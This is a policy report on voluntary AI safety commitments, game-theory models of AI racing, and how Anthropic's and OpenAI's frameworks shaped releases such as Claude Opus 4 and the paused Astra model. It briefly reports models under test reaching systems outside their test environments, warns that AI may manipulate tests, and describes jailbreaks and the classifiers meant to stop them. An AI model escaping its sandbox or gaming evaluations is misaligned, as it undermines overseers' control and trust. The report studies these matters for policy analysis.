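# How voluntary industry safety commitments shape which AI products firms build

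## What the commitments say and who has signed them

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make or keep. Most large AI companies have made several since 2023. They have promised governments that they will test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and let outsiders check the work. Some have also promised to hold a model back if its risks prove too great.

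It is easier to establish who made these promises than whether they change what reaches the public. Suppose one company has promised safety testing and its rival has not. The company's new model is nearly ready, but its testers want another month and the rival plans to launch next week. The company may lose customers if it keeps its promise, and it faces no fine for breaking it. The commitment has changed the product if it leads the company to release the model later or without some risky ability, but not if it only lengthens the safety document.

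The companies in this position are mostly frontier developers, which train models near the highest capability of the day. A model is the trained system underneath a product such as a chatbot, and one model usually runs many products. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, they used "frontier" for models that would exceed existing capabilities, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023).

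Many frontier developers also have a safety framework, their own written policy on which risks they test for and how they respond to the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits a model's misuse, theft or harmful behaviour, such as a filter on its answers.

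### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the Biden administration on eight promises. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, begins with red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Signatories promise to do this for all major public releases within the text's scope, with attention to weapons, hacking, bias and the capacity of models to copy themselves. They also promise to:

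- share information on risks with governments and each other;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests;
- put research on societal risks high on their agenda;
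- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the company's best existing model. The testing commitment therefore doesn't cover a smaller, cheaper model, however many people use it. The text sets no deadlines or pass mark for the tests and names no inspector. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

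As part of their promise to share information, the signatories pledged to establish or join a forum for common standards. Four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum, which they announced that same July. On 30 October, the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments of 2024

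The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They came from a wider range of countries than the companies that signed commitments in 2023. Nvidia and others joined later.

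Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company could reduce it. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds, which went further than anything in the 2023 list. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that published frameworks after Seoul. The later section on what signatories did covers how good those frameworks are and how far the companies follow them.

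In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry association. The commitments resemble the American ones of 2023 and cover safety teams, red-teaming, data security and openness about what models can do.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The Trump administration at first sought early access to models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show their most cyber-capable systems to national security agencies before launch. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The framework was still confidential three months later, so outsiders could not compare a company's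 conduct with its terms. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates wrote to the President asking for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, was public from its first day, 29 September 2026. It consists of one page of text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and one page of signatures. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general, because the President ordered federal agencies that same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six executives who signed alongside Donald Trump: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Microsoft and Amazon had people at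 the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but did not sign.

The Accord has four layers, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly the whole wording.

The **internal controls** commitment commits each company to monitoring what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Each company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

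**An empowered internal team.** A group inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.

**Outside audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

**Board review.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

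The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and they acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement. The text also contained no timeline.

The dates came from a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump announced the task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force", in October and chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead it. Semafor, which broke the story of the deadlines, called the Accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety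 Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House published the commitments that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and they correspond to the four layers as follows.

| Layer of the Accord | What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
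| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Empowered internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside audit | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board review | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The December list of companies replaces xAI, which was on the September list, with SpaceX, another Musk company. A company meets the audit deadline by hiring an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The company need only "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. None of the five steps depends on a product launch, so a company could release a new model in mid-January, before its auditor had examined anything, and still be on schedule. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier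 model developers* that nobody yet knows what would happen to a company that missed a date.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A day after that meeting, on 4 December 2026, a British foundation published ten principles for AI at a Buckingham Palace reception. King Charles III had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which hosts discussions on international affairs, ran confidential talks on the wording through the autumn.

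It is unclear whether anyone has actually signed the Dumfries House Principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to people who contributed to the principles, including participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of the same firms signatories. The difference matters for holding companies to the text, since a company whose employee joined a discussion has promised less than one whose chief executive signed.

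*Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (Thesis9, 2026) lists ten broad headings, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". Each heading comes with practical implications, some of which are more definite. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI takes part in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. Ditchley says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, and no organization checks whether companies comply.

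### What the promises bind

These texts contain three kinds of commitment, which affect a nearly finished product in different ways. A procedural commitment requires the company to carry out an activity, such as a test, report or audit, but not to reach a particular result. A safeguard commitment requires it to put a protection in or around the model. A product commitment bars it from building or releasing a certain model.

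Most of what companies have signed is procedural. In the 2023 White House list, four of the eight promises are procedural (red-teaming, sharing information, rewarding people who report flaws, and publishing reports). Two are safeguards (protecting model weights and marking AI-generated media). Another supports research. The remaining promise concerns what companies build, but it commits them to building more, for worthy purposes, and doesn't exclude any products.

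Suppose the red team at the company in the opening example finds that the new model gives real help to someone planning a biological attack. Under the 2023 text, the company has kept its testing promise once the team has finished testing. It must then publish a report that includes its safety evaluations, though it may leave out details about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. Retraining the model, adding a filter, postponing the launch and going ahead as planned are all consistent with the testing and reporting promises.

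The Accord works similarly. Its auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. A company with strict controls that occasionally fail could therefore get a worse report than one with weak controls that always work. Regular meetings on common standards might eventually fix this, but each company sets its own standards for the 31 January deadline.

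The line on hacking is the strongest part of the Accord because it describes how a model must behave, not just what staff must do. A company that took it literally would have to withhold or rebuild an agent that kept breaking into other people's systems, although the first thing due under this layer is a roadmap.

Safeguard promises affect the product more directly, though customers may never notice them. Securing the weights of an unreleased model, for example, doesn't change what customers see. Marking AI-generated images does change the output, and the 2023 text is fairly specific about how to do it. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user, and the default voices of AI assistants are exempt.

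The commitment that most clearly concerns products is the one from Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. Even this depends on a procedure, because a company has to set its own threshold and measure the risk before it knows whether the commitment applies. Some of the Dumfries principles also concern products. For instance, a right of appeal to a human would affect the design of any system that helps decide medical treatment or prison sentences. But the principles give no test for whether a product is "safe" or "honest".

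Most commitments therefore affect products only indirectly, if at all. A red team might find a flaw that an engineer then fixes, or an auditor's report might alarm a director, who then asks for a delay. In each case someone with authority has to act on the findings, and a promise to follow the procedure does not oblige anyone to do that.

### Joint promises and promises made alone

In the joint agreements above, several companies accept the same text, and each can see which rivals have accepted it. A safety framework is a promise that a company makes alone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example, defines a series of capability thresholds, each of which calls for stricter safety and security measures than the one before. The series is loosely modeled on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. The policy is more specific than any of the joint texts about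 which capabilities trigger which protections. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Anthropic as saying that "our goal is not to prohibit development of these models" and that it wants to enable their safe use.

Companies can revise the safety commitments they write for themselves. METR notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks, and by the time it counted twelve published frameworks, Anthropic's was at version 2.2 and OpenAI's at version 2. Some revision is sensible, since the science of testing models is young and a threshold that looked right in 2023 may measure the wrong thing now. But the company decides when to revise and whether to tighten or loosen its policy, and it may do so while a finished model is waiting for release. The joint texts are harder for any one signatory to change, but they are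 also vaguer, probably because companies with different products and different tolerances for risk all had to agree to them.

The Seoul commitments combine the two forms, since the signatories jointly promised that each would write its own framework. One signatory might therefore have to hold back a model under its own threshold, while another with a higher threshold could launch an equally capable one.

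## Why a firm would accept a safety rule that its rivals might break

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company can lose market share by doing extra testing. The company might still want a rule that restrains all AI companies, since an accident at one could hurt them all. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when such a rule would last.

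### Two companies and one rule

Suppose two AI companies split a market worth 100 evenly. Both have promised to follow a safety rule, such as a month of testing before each launch. Keeping the rule costs a company 10 (c). A company that drops the rule while its rival keeps it launches sooner and takes 20 of the rival's sales (s). Each company that drops the rule also creates a risk of an accident that would frighten customers and bring lawsuits. The expected harm to each company is 15 (h), whichever one causes the accident. If both drop the rule, neither takes sales from the other, and each faces an expected harm of 30 (2h).

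The table gives company A's result first and company B's second.

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 40, 40 | 5, 55 |
| A drops the rule | 55, 5 | 20, 20 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 40 by keeping it and 55 by dropping it. If B drops the rule, A gets 5 by keeping it and 20 by dropping it. A does better by 15 either way if it drops the rule, so it does. B reasons the same way, and each gets 20 instead of the 40 they would get if both kept the rule. Their promises to keep it make no difference because they don't change any of the payoffs in the table.

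A company that drops the rule alone is free-riding, meaning it benefits from safety that only its rival pays for. The rival spends 10 and reduces each company's expected harm by 15, but gets only half of the total benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the same problem among frontier developers. One developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, so purely self-interested firms would take much less care than is efficient. The table leaves out harm to the public.

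### How large the penalty must be

A company that breaks the rule saves c, gains s and suffers h from its own breach. Its gain is therefore c + s − h, or 15 here. (The harm from a rival's breach reaches it in any case, so that part cancels out.) Now add a sanction, meaning any loss imposed on a firm for breaking a commitment, such as a fine, expulsion or lost customers. If the expected sanction is F, the company keeps the rule when

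F ≥ c + s − h.

F is the average loss across all breaches, including those nobody detects. If monitors detect 30% of breaches, a company that gets caught must lose 50, as much as its entire half of the market, for F to reach 15. If monitors detect 75%, a loss of 20 is enough.

The result changes a lot with s and h. In practice, s depends on things like how easily customers switch and how many rivals are close behind. The table holds c at 10.

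| Situation | s | h | Gain from breaking the rule | Loss needed at 30% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Customers rarely switch | 5 | 15 | 0 | none |
| A breach badly hurts both companies | 20 | 35 | −5 | none |
| A breaker takes the rival's whole share | 50 | 15 | 45 | 150 |
| Outsiders suffer nearly all the harm | 20 | 2 | 28 | 93 |

If a firm that breaks the rule can take its rival's whole share, the penalty needed to deter it is larger than the entire market, so nobody could collect it. Even a penalty that took all 100 of the firm's sales would deter it only if monitors caught at least 45% of breaches, so the promise can't hold without much better detection.

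When outsiders suffer nearly all the harm, the companies get 46 each if both drop the rule and only 40 each if both keep it. They might still sign for the publicity or to head off a law. With these values of c and s, a shared rule is both worth having for the companies and hard to keep only when h is between 5 and 30.

### Trust and repeated dealings

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, used a similar table with letters instead of numbers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five factors that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly, expecting others to do the same. Four concern the payoffs: a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from cheating alone, and a worse result when both cheat. The fifth is trust, or how likely a company thinks the other is to cooperate.

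Trust makes no difference in the original example, because breaking the rule pays 15 more whatever the rival does. It matters if the damage from breaking the rule depends on what the rival does. Suppose a company that breaks the rule loses 20 in reputation if its rival has kept it, because the contrast looks bad, but loses nothing if both have broken it. A lone breaker now gets 35, which is less than the 40 it would get by keeping the rule. If both break the rule, they still get 20 each, and a company that keeps it alone still gets 5. The company does better to keep the rule if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to keep it. In such a market, a promise could work without any further penalty as long as each company believed the other, and published evidence of compliance would help them do so.

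Askell and colleagues add that cooperation is generally easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the companies in the original example face the same choice every year, and each abandons the rule permanently once it sees the other break it. A company that breaks the rule first gains 15 in the first year and loses 20 in every later year. Keeping the rule pays if the company values next year's money at 43% or more of this year's, which most companies do. If a breach stays hidden for two years, the threshold rises to 65%. The argument fails if one company expects to get so far ahead that its rival's later conduct no longer matters.

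Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between cooperating and cheating is a simplification. Real companies can invest more or less in safety, fall short without meaning to, or disagree about whether someone has broken the agreement. Disagreement seems especially likely with texts like the White House Accord, which leaves each company to set its own controls.

### Races with a large prize

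*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also share a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

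If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race, and e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is still 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still run a 60% risk.

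Knowing each other's capabilities can make the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. For two fully hostile teams with μ at 1, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster when they have this knowledge, compared with 50% when they don't.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, firms divide limited resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor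 speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar situation, which it calls the "suicide region", in races where the winner takes nearly everything.

The two-company game can also leave both companies carrying on at a loss. If h rises to 28 and the other numbers stay the same, each company gets −6 when both drop the rule. But a company that kept the rule while its rival dropped it would get −8, and one that left the market would still lose 28 from its rival's breach. An expected penalty of 2 for breaking the rule would be enough to prevent this, though a winner-takes-all prize would make s, and the penalty needed, far larger.

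### Whether one company's promise slows the others

In the two-company game, one company's restraint has no effect on the other's choice. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, a company that convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab's restraint would reduce the risk of catastrophe, using three labs in a period when AI increasingly automates AI research. In the starting case, each lab spends half of its computing power on making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts that research almost to nothing, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule held all three to the same low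 level, the risk would fall to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. Gan also found that rivals may respond to a small cut by speeding up if the prize for leading is small relative to the rest of what the firms stand to lose.

A voluntary promise to go slowly would not last in this model. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (a measure of accumulated risk) by 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least

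Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers this comes to about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Nearly all of the difference comes from the prize for being early, which corresponds to s in the two-company game. A small part comes from each lab counting only its own third of the harm.

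Gan applied the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. If the Accord's audits led every lab to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also race harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

The starting risk of 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the results depend heavily on it. When Gan started from 25%, a rule for all labs lowered the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a rule for all labs is more useful than the exact percentages.

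### Promises with a sanction attached

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model safety commitments that carry a penalty for breaking them. Pairs of companies race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Working safely costs money in each round. A company that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains. Before the race, each company can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A company that commits and then cheats faces a sanction that slows it down, while one that never commits can take risks without punishment.

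The researchers let companies copy whichever strategies earned the most. What happened depended on the chance of disaster for a company that skipped every precaution:

- Below about 33%, companies as a group did best by taking risks, and those that openly refused to commit came to dominate.
- Between about 33% and 78%, the companies would all have gained from safety, but each was tempted to cut corners. In the lower part of this range, the most successful companies committed, kept their word and punished cheats.
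- Above about 78%, companies chose safety without needing an agreement.

Firms that broke the rule could survive when punishing them slowed the punishing firm as much as the rule-breaker. Punishment by an outside body gave broadly similar results, though a weaker sanction prevented less of the unsafe behaviour in the middle range.

The model suggests one reason to accept a rule that rivals might break: the company is bound only if its rival makes the same promise, and it can retaliate if the rival cheats. Competitor clauses in some safety frameworks also make a firm's duties depend on its rivals. The White House Accord has no penalties, so in this model it would attract companies that sign and then cheat. The finding that low-risk races need no restraint is less convincing, because a 30% chance of disaster is acceptable in the model only because the disaster harms no one but the company that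 caused it.

The threat of a new race can deter firms from breaking a safety rule, even without a formal penalty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, g, where the top development speed is 1. If either company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

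If the risk from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety research is stable and an all-out race is not. Between these thresholds, either pace can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. A joint promise seems most likely to make a difference in this range, because it can change the companies' expectations without changing the payoffs.

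In the middle range, each company can deter the other from breaking the rule by threatening to race forever after a breach. Secrecy weakens this threat, because a company that hides its progress can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten that delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities increased the danger, but teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use what they know to judge whether cutting corners might win, but not to retaliate. Companies that release one model after another fit Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better, at least until one of them expects a lead that nobody can close.

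People may also weigh risks differently from the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but they raised that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the condition. Players chose unsafe development about as often with a 90% maximum as with 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would make an unsafe move in the next round, and players who were behind took more risks than those ahead.

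The researchers had not planned the analyses of opponents and race position in advance, and the players weren't running companies. But if executives behave similarly, a larger h would restrain them less than the formula predicts, and one visible breach could quickly lead to others.

### When safety work pays for itself

Most of these models treat safety as a pure cost, or at least as something that slows a company down. Gan's leaves out revenue from customers. But some safety work makes a product more useful. A customer service chatbot that doesn't leak personal data is safer and easier to sell. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider sells its AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies, which bear the costs when the model is unsafe. These businesses are willing to pay the provider for more safety training.

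In the two-company game, c is negative when safety work earns more than it costs. Suppose it earns 10 more, so c is −10. Each company gets 60 if both keep the rule, while a lone breaker gets 55. If the rival breaks the rule, a company gets 25 by keeping it and 20 by breaking it. Keeping the rule is better by 5 in both cases, so the rule needs no penalty. But a negative c isn't always enough. If a breaker could take 50 from its rival instead of 20, breaking the rule would earn 25 more than keeping it, and the companies would need a penalty again.

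Competition doesn't always reduce safety. But where safety work pays for itself, a voluntary commitment matters less, because a firm would do the work without one.

Whether c is negative probably depends on who would get hurt. Customers will pay to avoid harm to themselves if they can tell which product is safer, although Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can't easily judge a complex model. Customers have less reason to pay to protect strangers, such as the victims of AI-generated intimate images or of a biological attack. A company that has made a vague promise can therefore concentrate on the safety work its customers want and neglect the work that protects everyone else.

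## How a commitment enters a release decision

Keeping the promises in a safety framework takes several months and involves many people, from the researchers who write the tests to the executives who approve the launch.

| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the risks | Company leaders, with expert advice | Accounts of how someone could cause great harm | The list leaves out a danger |
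| Test the model | Safety researchers and invited outsiders | Exam-style questions, practical tasks, red-teaming | Weak tests hide what the model can do |
| Compare the results with a threshold | Safety staff, then senior leaders | Test scores and expert opinion | The results fit either answer |
| Add safeguards | Engineers and security staff | Practice attacks before launch | Attackers get through, or the safeguards block harmless requests |
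| Approve the release | Senior executives, with some board oversight | Internal reports and advice | The people deciding also want the launch |
| Watch the released model | Safety and security teams | Usage records and outside reports | A new attack spreads before the company responds |

Nearly everyone in the second column works for the company. Anthropic published an unusually full account of its May 2025 launch of Claude Opus 4, which shows how the steps work in practice.

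### What triggered Anthropic's stricter protections

At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security against skilled non-state attackers.

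A model crossed one threshold for moving up to ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company also had to move up to ASL-3 if it could not establish that a model was far enough below that threshold.

The first warning came from an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stayed under ASL-2 but had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model under ASL-3 whether or not tests proved the need. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before they were essential and expected to need time to fix their faults.

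Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, and it kept the option of returning to ASL-2. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, so Anthropic released it under ASL-2. Anthropic therefore gave two models from the same family different protections because of their test results.

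Such results depend on how hard the testers try. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy's change log that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model tested that way can look less capable than it would be when used by someone determined, although Anthropic thought the risk of a large error was low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

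### The classifiers and what they cost

To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic added classifiers to Opus 4, which are separate language models that read both the user's messages and Claude's replies and block a narrow range of harmful content as it appears. Anthropic sorted uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, possibly acceptable but close to dangerous, and clearly acceptable. It generated artificial requests and answers for each group, then trained the classifiers on them to block harmful exchanges and allow permitted ones.

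Anthropic mainly aims to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing requests that reliably get past all of a model's protections. Making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps, and an attacker would probably need help with many of them. A universal jailbreak could provide help with every step, whereas a trick that extracts one answer would be of little use. Anthropic therefore doesn't aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

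Sharma and colleagues published the research behind the system as *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In an automated test, their classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The share of users' ordinary requests that the model refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the model cost 23.7% more to run.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers used with Opus 4 substantially reduced successful jailbreaks at a "moderate" computing cost, and wrongly blocked significantly fewer requests than the research version. Outside estimates of the extra cost, in *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the launch, and the discussion around it, ranged from about 1% to 10%. Some estimates were lower partly because the same classifiers add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

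Testers still found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found ways to fix them. All these results come from tests in which people and programs attacked the system. They show that the classifiers make misuse harder, but not how many real attacks the classifiers have prevented.

The wrongly refused requests probably affect biologists most, because their legitimate work can resemble an attacker's. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain blocks after checking who they are, how secure they are and whether they have followed its rules.

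ASL-3 also brought more than 100 security controls, which users never see. For example, two people must authorise access to the model's weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that stealing them would mean moving an unusual amount of data, which gives security staff a chance to notice and stop the transfer.

### Approval and monitoring

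Under the version of the policy in force at the time, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model had adequate safeguards. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company assesses the risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A committee of the board oversees major releases, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. In both companies, the executives who weigh the safety evidence are also responsible for sales and for keeping up with rivals.

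Work on safeguards continues after a release is approved. After the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic used slower and more accurate programs to review conversations for attacks that the classifiers had missed. These programs can't stop a conversation in progress, but they help the company estimate how often its defences fail. Anthropic also paid outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

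When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can use a language model to write many variations on it, then retrain the classifiers to recognise them. The company aims to do this within days or weeks, depending on the threat. The method works best against attacks similar to the known one, so a new kind of attack may work for some time before the classifiers are retrained to recognise it.

### Whether the policy led Anthropic to build the classifiers

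In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave the classifiers as its example. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its own policy worked, but the timing supports the claim. It published a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it launched Opus 4. The plan included real-time classifiers, later review of conversations, exemptions for trusted users and a rapid response to jailbreaks, all of which were part of the system around Opus 4.

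The policy made safeguards a condition of launching certain models, which gave managers a reason to fund the classifiers and gave engineers a deadline. Anthropic also had other reasons to build them, such as protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits after an attack. Customer demand is unlikely to explain them, because they mostly protect people other than the customers and sometimes block customers' harmless requests.

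### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses capability thresholds. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

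By then OpenAI had already seen that a model could do damage before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a hacking test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

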